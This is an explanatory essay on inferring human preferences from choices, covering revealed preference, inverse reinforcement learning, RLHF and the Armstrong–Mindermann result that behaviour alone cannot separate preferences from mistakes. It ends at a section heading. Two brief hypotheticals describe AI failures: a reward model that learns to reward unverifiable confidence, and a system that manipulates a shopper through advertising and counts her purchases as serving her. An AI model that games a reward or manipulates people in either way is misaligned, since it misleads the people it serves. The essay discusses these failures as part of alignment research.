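# Inferring what people want from what they choose: which standard of rationality to measure mistakes against

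## What an observer must assume to read preferences from choices

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what the person does. Economists infer preferences from purchases and savings to judge whether a policy makes people better off, and developers of AI systems fit models of human preferences so that the systems can act on them. A preference here is a ranking of outcomes by how much a person wants them. The observer sees only behaviour, and some process, sound or faulty, turns the person's wants into that behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this process a planner. To recover the ranking, the observer has to assume something about the planner, including how and when it goes wrong.

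### Ten evenings of donuts and salad

A woman chooses between a donut and a salad every evening. Over ten evenings, she eats the donut eight times and the salad twice. Does she prefer donuts?

Suppose that she picks whatever she prefers 80% of the time and the other option the remaining 20%. If she prefers donuts, the probability of her ten choices, in the order she made them, is 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. If she prefers salad, it is 0.2⁸ × 0.8², or about 0.0000016. The first probability is (0.8/0.2)⁶ = 4,096 times the second. The exponent is six because the two salad evenings cancel two of the donut evenings. An observer who started with even odds would become almost certain that she prefers donuts.

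Suppose instead that she walks home past the donut shop, and that temptation makes her buy the donut on 80% of evenings whatever she prefers. The probability of her behaviour over the ten evenings is then 0.8⁸ × 0.2² on both hypotheses, and the ratio is 1 to 1. Her choices therefore give no information about her preference, however many evenings we observe.

An observer seldom knows which planner a person uses. The general formula therefore adds up over all the candidates:

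$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

Here π is the behaviour, p is a planner, and R is a reward function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person wants more. For each planner, the observer works out how probable the behaviour would be if a person with reward function R used that planner, then multiplies this by P(p), the observer's prior probability for that planner. The observer then adds up the results. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the left-hand side is undefined without P(p).

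Even a little doubt about the planner greatly weakens the inference. If the observer assigns 99% probability to the planner that picks the preferred food four times in five and 1% to the temptation planner, the ratio in favour of "prefers donuts" drops from 4,096 to about 98. More evenings with the same proportion of choices can never raise it above 100. If the observer assigns 50% to each planner, the ratio stays just under 2.

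An observer may learn more about preferences from a different kind of behaviour than from more evenings of the same kind. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) studies a case similar to the donut example. A simulated agent moves around a small map with a vegetarian cafe and branches of a donut chain. In three episodes it ends up at a donut store twice and at the cafe once, and on its way to the cafe it takes a long route that avoids passing the donuts. The paper's model allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at delay d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, with k setting the steepness. A nearby donut can then briefly outweigh a better meal further away. This model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the cafe, whereas a model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts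 and had to treat the detour as noise.

Of 50 human judges who saw the same episodes, 54% (±7 points) chose the cafe. This is close to an even split, so the experiment is weak evidence that the cafe is the right answer. It does suggest that many people don't assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one. But an observer can read the detour as a sign of self-control only if the kinds of agent they are considering already include planners who face temptation.

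### Three fields with the same problem

Economists call this practice revealed preference, and it originated in Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the simplest definition: X is at least as good as Y for a person if and only if she chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. Taken literally, this makes the donut eater indifferent, since she has chosen each food when the other was available. Some economists go further and treat preference as nothing more than a pattern in choices. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, replies that this misdescribes what economists do, because the preferences they work with are subjective states, which determine choices only in combination with beliefs. A woman who buys a donut because she thinks the salad bar has closed acts on a belief as well as a taste. Anyone who says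 that she gave in to temptation already accepts Hausman's view, because giving in requires a preference separate from the pattern of her choices.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward function and a system learns to collect as much reward as it can. Computer scientists also study the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", which assumes a planner that makes no mistakes. Even under that assumption, many reward functions fit the same behaviour (a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal), so Ng and Russell proposed picking one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Later researchers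 mostly relaxed the assumption to allow random mistakes, much like those of the 80% planner above.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies the idea to the outputs of AI models. People compare two outputs and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward function to many such comparisons, then train the model to score highly on it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find that RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning both assume that people approximately maximise a reward. They find the same assumption in research on recommender systems, where many papers rely on the assumption that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding. The donut case applies here too. If raters tended to approve of confident answers they couldn't check, developers who read every approval as a preference would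 end up rewarding confidence.

### Why not simply copy the behaviour?

A system could avoid this difficulty by imitating what people do in each situation, without inferring what they want. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, researchers prefer to learn a reward function when the system must outperform people, when it must work in new environments, or when someone needs to interpret what it has learned. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If a system has learned only that she chooses the donut on eight evenings out of ten, it has no basis for choosing her meal in a town that sells neither donuts nor salad. A record of what she wants from a meal would still help it choose.

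Driving is a standard example of a task where it is hard to write down exactly how to trade one consideration off against another. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) inferred the trade-off from an expert's demonstrations, treating the reward as a weighted sum of known features. Their system is guaranteed to perform close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, though it may never recover that function. So as long as the aim is to match the person's performance, an error about what the person wants may do little harm.

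The error becomes serious when the system is supposed to choose better than the person does. Suppose the woman prefers salad but gives in to temptation on most evenings. A system that copied her would serve her salad on two evenings in ten. A system that inferred, at odds of 4,096 to 1, that she prefers donuts, and then tried to prevent her supposed mistakes, would never serve her salad.

### How people choose, and when they choose wrongly

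The descriptive question of how people choose is often confused with the normative question of which of their choices are mistakes, meaning choices that fail to serve their own preferences. A researcher can learn a good deal about the first from experiments without addressing the second.

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) reports on four American companies that changed what happens to new employees who do nothing about the retirement savings plan. Where employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after joining the company. Where the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were. The default has a large effect on enrolment. An economist who inferred preferences from enrolment would conclude under the first rule that most workers do not want to save through the plan, and under the second that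 nearly all of them do. The figures do not show which conclusion is right, or whether either is.

Beshears and colleagues build one of their methods from a behavioural model and a set of normative axioms. The model, with parameters estimated from data, covers everything that shapes choice, including errors. The axioms determine which of those parameters count as the person's true interests. They illustrate the need for the axioms with a person who gives full weight to the present and half weight to every later period. An investment takes away 4 units of her well-being and returns 6 one period later. Well in advance, both amounts are in the future, so the investment is worth −2 + 3 = 1 to her and she plans to make it. When the day comes, the loss is immediate and the value is −4 + 3 = −1, so she backs out. The model predicts the plan and the reversal equally well, so it gives no ground for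 calling either one the mistake.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that even unlimited data on choices would not be enough to identify a person's preferences. They imagine someone who picks candy over an apple and never gives up the option of candy when asked. She may like candy, or she may be happier in a place with only apples but unwilling to ask for that, because asking would mean admitting that she cannot resist candy. She would make the same choices in every situation under either explanation, but removing the candy would hurt her in the first case and help her in the second.

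Kőszegi and Rabin argue that choices can still reveal a mistake and a preference together if the observer adds a reasonable assumption from outside. In their example, a woman bets on coin flips. After three heads in a row, she turns down a bet paying 120 dollars on heads and 90 on tails, and takes one paying 85 on heads and 120 on tails. After three tails she does the reverse. If money is worth the same to her however the coin lands, she must believe that a run is due to end, which is the gambler's fallacy. Also after three heads, she prefers a gamble paying 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to one paying 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. Since she expects tails, she is in effect taking 4 oranges over 5 apples, so the observer can infer that she likes oranges more. An observer who assumed her beliefs were correct would have missed this. The inference rests on two things that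 the observer cannot learn from the bets: the assumption about money, and the rules of probability as the standard by which her belief is wrong.

That second ingredient is a benchmark, a standard of rational choice that an observer uses to judge which choices are mistakes. Inconsistency alone is not an adequate benchmark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who takes an apple when the fruit basket also holds an orange but declines it, out of politeness, when it is the last piece of fruit. She violates a standard condition on rational choice, that removing an option she would not have picked should leave her choice unchanged. To decide whether she made a mistake, the observer must first decide whether "an apple" and "the last apple" are the same outcome.

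Designers also need a standard of rationality when they decide which preferences an AI system should act on. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, contrasts a system that follows the preferences a person's behaviour reveals with one that follows the preferences the person would have if rational and informed. The second system would avoid many errors that come from ignorance and poor reasoning, but its designers have to apply what Gabriel calls a corrective lens to the preferences they observe. This goes beyond observation and requires them to decide what "rational" means. Showing that people fall short of a given standard does not settle whether that standard is the right one. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress, the claim that people behave roughly like maximisers of expected utility is separate from the claim that rational agents should, and one can reject the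 first while accepting the second.

The literature offers four main views on the benchmark, and they treat the donut eater differently. The first is that people are rational apart from random error and limited thinking, so her usual choice is good evidence of what she wants. The second takes expected utility as the benchmark, which means that a rational person has consistent preferences and sound probabilities and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. The observer then subtracts whatever biases pulled her away from that benchmark. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) follows Hausman in calling this procedure preference purification and evaluates it critically. The third is a weaker standard from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, under which an adult with working faculties who knows the relevant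 facts has authority over choices that concern only herself, so her choice to eat eight donuts stands even if it was foolish. The fourth and most sceptical view is that she may have no rational preference behind her choices, in which case the question of what she would want without the temptation may have no answer.

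## Why choices alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

An observer can't avoid choosing among these four views by collecting more data. Even a full record of what a person does doesn't show which of her choices were mistakes, so the observer has to bring in a benchmark from outside. Kőszegi and Rabin's candy eater was one example. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this holds in every case, and they argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

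### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows more than any real observer could. This observer knows the person's entire policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation she could face, and how each action changes the world, so watching her longer would reveal nothing new. The observer must still split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A planner–reward pair is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

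Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. With that planner, a woman who loves salad and a woman who hates it would behave identically all their lives. Even complete knowledge of behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. They treat this as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

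The ambiguity that Ng and Russell faced is milder, and it remains even when the observer knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result for an expert who follows a known, noisily rational rule. Attach any number Φ(s) to each state s, and change the reward for taking action a in state s to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

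where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The person collects a bonus on entering each state and pays it back on leaving, so no action becomes more attractive than before and her behaviour stays the same. Economists have the same difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks whether behaviour fixes a person's discount factor, rewards and beliefs, and answers that it doesn't without further restrictions. If the analyst can take the reward as known, for instance 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise, it becomes easier to identify the player's beliefs.

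The observer's assumptions can also be too weak for behaviour to reveal much. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that her average loss shrinks towards zero over time, her behaviour reveals her preferred action in each state but nothing general about how she ranks the others. Assuming that she makes random errors of a specific form gives much stronger guarantees, but she could follow that form perfectly only if she estimated her own rewards perfectly, as the paper acknowledges. All this work assumes something about the planner, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes what happens when the observer assumes nothing.

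### What a wrong guess could cost

A system that acts for someone needs to know how much harm a wrong guess could do. The usual measure is regret, the reward that the best policy would have earned minus the reward that the chosen policy earns:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}$$

Here π is the system's policy and V is the total reward it can expect, counted by the person's reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann take the following bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals:

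$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

Whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible regret. The observer can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with what the person does.

The half in the bound comes from a short argument. Let π′ and R be the policy and reward function that together give the largest regret, M. If the system's own policy π falls at least M/2 short of the best policy under R, the bound holds. Otherwise, π earns at least M/2 more than π′ under R. Reversing every sign in R then makes π earn at least M/2 less than π′, so π's regret under the reversed reward function is at least M/2.

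Suppose a system plans ten dinners for the donut eater, and each dinner is worth +1 if it is the food she prefers and −1 otherwise. Serving the wrong food every evening gives her −10 when she could have had +10, a regret of 20. Alternating the two foods limits the regret to 10 whichever she prefers, and no other menu can guarantee less. This is only a worst-case bound, and a system that happened to assume the right planner could serve her preferred food every evening.

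### Five explanations of the same dinners

We can compare the rival explanations if we assume the donut eater follows a fixed rule. If her bus drops her at one stop, she walks past the donut shop and buys a donut, and if it drops her at the other, she goes straight home and makes a salad. Over ten evenings she has eight donuts and two salads. A sensible explanation is that she prefers salad and gives in when she sees donuts.

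She might instead have no preferences. Her reward function would then be zero everywhere, and her planner would be a fixed habit of eating a donut when she takes one route and a salad when she takes the other.

Or she might be perfectly rational and want exactly what she does. Her reward function assigns 1 to buying a donut on the shop route, 1 to making a salad on the other route, and 0 to anything else. Her planner picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward.

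Or she might be perfectly anti-rational. In that case, her reward function assigns −1 to whatever she does and 0 to the alternative, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest reward. She always wants the option she doesn't choose, such as salad when she buys a donut.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these three pairs degenerate. In each, one half restates the policy and the other does almost nothing. Their other rival explanation is harder to dismiss, because it is the sensible explanation with both parts reversed. The negative of a planner, −p, flips the reward function before using it, so −p(R) = p(−R). The pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), since the two reversals cancel. Under this explanation, the donut eater prefers donuts, buys one whenever she sees them, and picks the food she likes less whenever she doesn't see them.

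| Explanation | What she wants | When she goes wrong | What a system should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Salad | The eight donut evenings | Salad every evening |
| Reversed temptation | Donuts | The two salad evenings | Donuts every evening |
| Fixed habit | Nothing | Never | Anything |
| Perfect rationality | Whatever she eats | Never | What she already eats |
| Perfect anti-rationality | Whatever she doesn't eat | Every evening | The other food each time |

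All five make identical predictions about what she will do, so no test of predictive accuracy can separate them.

*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier post by Armstrong, makes the point with a simple machine. The machine presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. It might want to press the first button, in which case the switch is like coercive brain surgery. It might want to press the second, in which case the switch is like freeing it from tiresome social obligations. Or the switch might change which button gives it pleasure. One reader objected that the machine is even less like a person than a thermostat is, and another that asking what it wants makes no more sense than asking what a retractable pen wants. Armstrong answered that many human values that people haven't examined closely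 behave like the machine, because considerations that may or may not have anything to do with value sway them.

A less artificial example, from Armstrong and Mindermann, is someone who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. One account consistent with her purchase is that she is rational throughout and wants the product once she has seen the advertisement. Another is that her preferences never changed and the advertiser overrode them. A system that adopted the first account could manipulate her and count the resulting purchases as a service to her.

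### Does the simplest explanation win?

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test the most general formal version of this rule, which uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A million nines have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them, whereas a million random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them. A common simplicity prior gives an explanation of complexity K a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit of program length halves the weight.

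One might expect explanations as strange as the degenerate pairs to need long programs. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that they don't. Start from the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. A short routine applies its planner to its reward function and so produces the policy. Another short routine turns the policy into a habit and attaches a reward of zero. To build the perfectly rational pair, a routine pays a reward of 1 for following the policy and attaches a planner that picks the highest reward. The anti-rational pair needs only a change of signs. If these routines never add more than c bits, then

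$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \;\le\; K(\text{simplest compatible pair}) + c$$

If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the routines take 200, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200. A similar proof shows that the complexity of the reversed pair differs from that of the sensible pair by at most c in either direction, since reversing the signs a second time restores the original.

The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum complexity, but not that the sensible pair is further from it. If the sensible pair were the simplest, and 200 bits simpler than a degenerate pair, the simplicity prior would give it 2²⁰⁰ times that pair's weight and would pick the right explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need the sensible pair to be considerably more complex than the minimum. They argue that it is, but label this a conjecture. Proving it would require a formal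 definition of "sensible", which they use to mean compatible with human judgements about rationality, and such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

Their main argument is that a sensible pair contains a lot of detail about bias. Anchoring, for example, is a bias in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. In the experiment they cite, the number was the last digits of each participant's social security number. A sensible pair has to specify how far the number shifts each person's offer, and why the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to specify the size of the mistake in every situation. The degenerate pairs contain almost no such detail, because under each of them the person is either never wrong or wrong by the same amount at every step.

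Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that much of this detail is missing from the policy and depends on who is judging. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People within one culture also disagree about which answers are rational, as Slovic and Tversky found in 1974, and the order of survey questions changes how people report their values. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences and haven't found one, which they call indicative but not a proof.

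Armstrong later gave a shorter version in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* (2021): a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than the person's complete policy, so the extra information must come from elsewhere. One reader doubted this, since behaviour also contains a lot of information. The reply was that "people are always fully rational and do what they want" explains all behaviour and is simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

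I would put the weak point elsewhere.

Extra information adds complexity only if no short program can compute it from what is already there. If the donut eater's brain contains something like a ranking of foods and a weakness for what she sees, the shortest program for her behaviour might compute the sensible pair as one of its steps. Nobody has found such a program, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because nobody has found the shortest program for any person's behaviour.

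The same trick works in physics. A physicist could put the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and add laws that do nothing, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The argument against the sensible pair's simplicity therefore depends on the conjecture, which is plausible but unproven.

The reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. "Pick the higher number" and "pick the lower number" need programs of about the same length, and so do "salad is better" and "donuts are better". Simplicity would favor one of them slightly at most, and which one could depend on the programming language. A physicist can ignore two cancelling minus signs in a theory because they don't change its predictions. But a system that serves dinner acts on the reward function alone, without the planner that cancels its sign, so the sign determines whether the donut eater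 gets donuts or salad.

### Other measures of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair and every rival needs an enormous program. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversion routines above are short. For example, picking the highest of several numbers takes little more than a loop and a comparison in most ordinary languages. They admit that deciding how short is short enough is a matter of intuition. But the dependence on language gives an observer little help in practice, because designing a language around the sensible pair requires already knowing which pair that is.

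The fixed habit alone is enough to defeat a prior based on speed, because it ignores its reward function and takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that count computing time, one that adds the running time to the program length and one that adds the logarithm of the running time, and the fixed habit does well on both. The perfectly rational pair is slower, because its planner has to run the whole policy once for every available action to find the one with a reward of 1. To show that the perfectly rational and anti-rational pairs also do well, they have to assume that the planner can read the reward function's source code. The planner can then detect that the code merely wraps the policy, and run the policy only once. They only sketch this proof.

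Others have suggested limiting the complexity of the planner or of the reward function. But a limit on the reward function still allows the fixed habit, which has the simplest possible reward function, and a limit on the planner still allows the perfectly rational pair, which has a very simple planner. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. However, one could then explain the woman's choices by habit in half of the situations and by perfect rationality in the other half, which spreads the complexity across both parts but explains her no better.

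### Words, wider behaviour and brains

Asking the woman what she wants cannot separate her preferences from her mistakes either, because her answer is also behaviour, and the policy already includes everything she would say to any question. On the anti-rational account, she wants to mislead the questioner and fails every time. *Normative assumptions* (2017), a post by Armstrong on answers, emotions and narratives, considers training a system on labelled examples of lies and half-truths so that it can discount them. But people have to supply the labels, which are open to the same doubts as the original statements.

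Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house, kings over tens. Her opponent Bob, who has been betting very confidently, can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Alice calls. She may want money and expect to win, because Bob is unlikely to hold both tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Her call is consistent with both explanations, though watching her in more situations would help a real observer a great deal.

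*Figuring out what Alice wants* (2018), another of Armstrong's posts, grants that Alice's friends could soon tell whether she wants Bob or money by watching how she responds when Bob flirts, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. Armstrong replies that her friends interpret these actions using assumptions about what people are like. Without those assumptions, they couldn't rule out an Alice who wants Bob but behaves in every situation as the money-loving Alice would. She would be very strange, but the judgement that people aren't like that is an assumption her friends bring to the evidence.

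Evidence about what happens in the brain goes beyond the policy, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the program could tell which one it was, provided that the variable named "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and for a brain, somebody has to establish what the parts represent.

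Armstrong develops this worry in *Learning human preferences*, which separates knowledge of what an agent does, knowledge of its mechanism, and knowledge of what each part of the mechanism means. He argues that simplicity is a good guide for inferring the mechanism from behaviour, but a poor one for inferring what its parts mean. Someone could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" on a diagram of the mechanism without changing any of its connections. They could also draw the boundaries so that the part that selects actions takes up nearly the whole brain, which amounts to the fixed-habit explanation again.

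Further assumptions would narrow the options. We could assume, for example, that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. A reader raised the deeper difficulty that preferences may be something observers calculate from the brain's mechanism rather than a part of it. If so, even a complete map of the woman's brain would not show which calculation to use.

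### The assumptions people share

People judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. This agreement would be a mystery if the theorem applied to people without qualification, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions. Armstrong's post on regret, *Normative assumptions*, defines one as an assumption that distinguishes between planner–reward pairs that lead to the same policy. An observer can build such an assumption into the prior over planners and reward functions, or apply it as an extra adjustment after each observation.

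The post's example is the assumption that people's expressions of regret reveal what they want. A man randomly receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says he is happy when he gets the sword and unhappy when he gets the iPhone. If his regret is truthful, he values the sword more. He might still be anti-rational, because he might want the sword, want to lie about it, and botch the lie. Suppose he can also act to raise his chances of getting the sword, and in many trials he does so and then says he is pleased. Calling him anti-rational now requires a more complicated planner, one that fails at some kinds of action but not others. Rationality begins to be the simpler explanation, but only because of the assumption about regret.

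The assumption has obvious exceptions. The man may be speaking to a formal relative who has just given him the present. A reader also pointed out that an observer would learn nothing from the regret of someone who regretted every choice. If the donut eater says each morning that she wishes she had eaten salad, her regret supports the temptation explanation, unless she thinks a health-conscious friend expects her to say so. The observer therefore needs further assumptions about when regret is sincere, and the more exceptions these contain, the less simplicity can help the observer choose between explanations.

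Other assumptions concern what should not affect a choice. Armstrong's post on answers, emotions and narratives illustrates these by varying the anchoring experiment. In a quiet classroom, people offer less for a product after hearing a low random number. Suppose they also offer less after the seller insults them, whether in private or in a broadcast to the world. The change in behaviour is the same in all three cases, but Armstrong calls the response to the number a bias, the response to the public insult perfectly rational, and the response to the private insult something in between. He thinks the difference lies in the stories people tell about themselves, in which pride and reputation count as real concerns and a random number does not.

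A commenter added that the usual proof of irrationality, a series of trades that steadily drains someone's money, has the same gap. A person who enjoyed making the trades would be paying for entertainment. To call her irrational, an observer must already have a view about what people care about.

Armstrong describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because a system could learn the assumptions people already use to interpret one another's behaviour. In the discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a critic objected that these assumptions are no easier to recover from behaviour than preferences are. Armstrong agreed, but did not think either task was insoluble. The critic also worried that a system might adopt a mistaken judgement about what someone wants that people would give up after more thought.

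Armstrong's position makes it hard to say what such a mistake would be. In the post on regret, he holds that normative assumptions partly define the true reward function, rather than helping an observer find one that exists independently of them. The only test he allows is whether the definition seems a good one to us. A reader replied that this assumes there are no moral facts for the assumptions to match. Someone who thinks the donut eater has a real preference, whatever her neighbours believe, can accept every theorem in the paper and still hold that widely shared assumptions about her are false. Agreement among people would then show only that their assumptions are similar, not that they are right.

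Recent work on inferring rewards has mostly accepted the impossibility result and looked for the missing information elsewhere. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) conclude that a method must either assume how people turn rewards into behaviour or learn it from cases in which the rewards are already known. They do the second, training a system on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. The system doesn't need a model of the planner, but the people it later observes must behave in the same way as those in the examples. To use this method on the donut eater, researchers would need examples of other people who give in to donuts as she does and whose real preference between donuts and salad was already known.

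## The view that people are rational apart from random error and limited thinking

Most researchers who infer preferences from behaviour assume that people tend to choose the options they prefer, that their errors are random, and that worse errors are rarer. The usual mathematical form is the Boltzmann model, named after a distribution in statistical physics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it the most common model of approximately rational choice in machine learning and in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values. A refined version of the view adds that people have limited time, memory and information, and choose about as well as these limits allow.

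### From utilities to choices and back

Under the Boltzmann model, a person chooses option c with probability

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta U(c')}}$$

where U(c) is the utility of the option and the sum runs over everything on offer. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks better options. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the best option almost every time.

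Suppose a salad has utility 2 for her, a donut has utility 1, and β is 1. She chooses the salad with probability e²/(e² + e¹) = 7.39/10.11, or about 73%. If β were 3, she would choose it 95% of the time. Only the difference between the utilities matters, so utilities of 102 and 101 would also give 73% when β is 1.

The formula follows from one assumption, which Duncan Luce introduced in 1959, that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on what else is available. If she picks salad four times as often as soup when those are the only dishes, she also does so when the menu includes pasta. An observer can choose any option z as a reference and give each option x a weight w(x), the probability that she picks x divided by the probability that she picks z. By Luce's assumption, the ratio between the probabilities of any two options on any menu equals the ratio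 between their weights. Since the probabilities on a menu add up to 1, each equals the option's weight divided by the total weight. All the weights are positive, so the observer can write each one as exp(βU) by setting U = ln(w)/β. U is then only a record of how often she chooses things, and the claim that it measures how much she wants them is a further step.

*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) describes the other standard derivation of the Boltzmann formula, in which a person judges each option's utility with some random error and picks whichever looks best. If the errors are independent, this yields the formula only if they follow the extreme value distribution. Matějka and McKay note that there is no clear economic or psychological reason why the errors should follow that distribution.

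To infer preferences, the observer runs the formula backwards:

$$U(A) - U(B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The donut eater chooses donuts four times as often as salad, so at β = 1 the inferred reward for donuts is higher than the reward for salad by ln 4, or about 1.4. A reward function of zero everywhere no longer fits every possible pattern of choices. It predicts an even split between the two foods, so her choosing donuts eight times in ten is evidence against it. Observing more evenings makes the estimate more precise, because random errors cancel out.

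Her choices fix only the product of β and the gap, so a gap of 0.7 with β = 2 would produce the same dinners. The ranking is the same for any positive β. However, Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, also allow negative values, and a person with a very large negative β always picks the worst option. Reversing the sign of β and of every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as in the reversed explanation of the donut eater. An observer who takes β to be positive is therefore making a normative assumption, though a very mild one, that people's choices lean towards what they want.

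### Raters and taxi drivers

Bradley and Terry had proposed the two-option version of the formula in 1952, and RLHF uses this version. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the probability that a rater prefers the first of two outputs, with rewards r₁ and r₂, as a logistic function:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_1 - r_2)}}$$

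Dividing the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula by exp(βr₁) gives this expression. When β is 1, a rater who compares answers worth 2 and 1 therefore picks the better one 73% of the time, as often as the woman picks the salad. Developers usually use a single value of β, so they treat every rater as equally reliable on every question, but Horter and colleagues propose lowering β for judgements that look biased.

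Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the formula from single choices to sequences of actions. Many probability distributions over routes can match the average features of a driver's routes, such as miles on interstates and number of left turns. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution with maximum entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond those averages. The probability of a route is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

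They tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips. On average, its predictions matched 79% of the distance the drivers covered, compared with 72% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. This is good evidence about how the drivers drove, but not about whether any of their routes were mistakes.

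Anyone who applies the formula also has to decide what counts as an option. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. If the formula applies to whole routes, each has a probability of one third. If it applies to one turn at a time, the two routes that share a turn get 25% each and the third gets 50%. An observer who assumed the turn-by-turn version and watched a driver use all three routes equally often would infer that she liked the third route less than the other two.

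Gérard Debreu raised a related objection to Luce's assumption in 1960. Suppose a commuter takes the red bus and the train equally often, and the bus company adds an identical blue bus. The formula gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so she would now take a bus two times in three, although nothing she cares about has changed.

### The case for assuming random error

Even so, the model has advantages over richer ones. It adds only one number, β, to the person's utilities. A researcher who wants to model biases needs a list of them, and inferences may go wrong if the list omits an important one, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out. By Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, the researcher can't learn the biases from behaviour instead without adding outside assumptions.

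The model is also charitable, because an observer who uses it never concludes that a person regularly chooses against her own wishes. An observer who said that the donut eater really wants salad would be claiming to know what she wants better than her choices show it, and the observer could be wrong. The model does allow for slips, such as misreading a menu or pressing the wrong button, and predicts that slips with serious consequences are rare. It may be close to the truth for someone choosing between familiar options when nobody is trying to influence her.

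### An employee who leaves the ticked box alone

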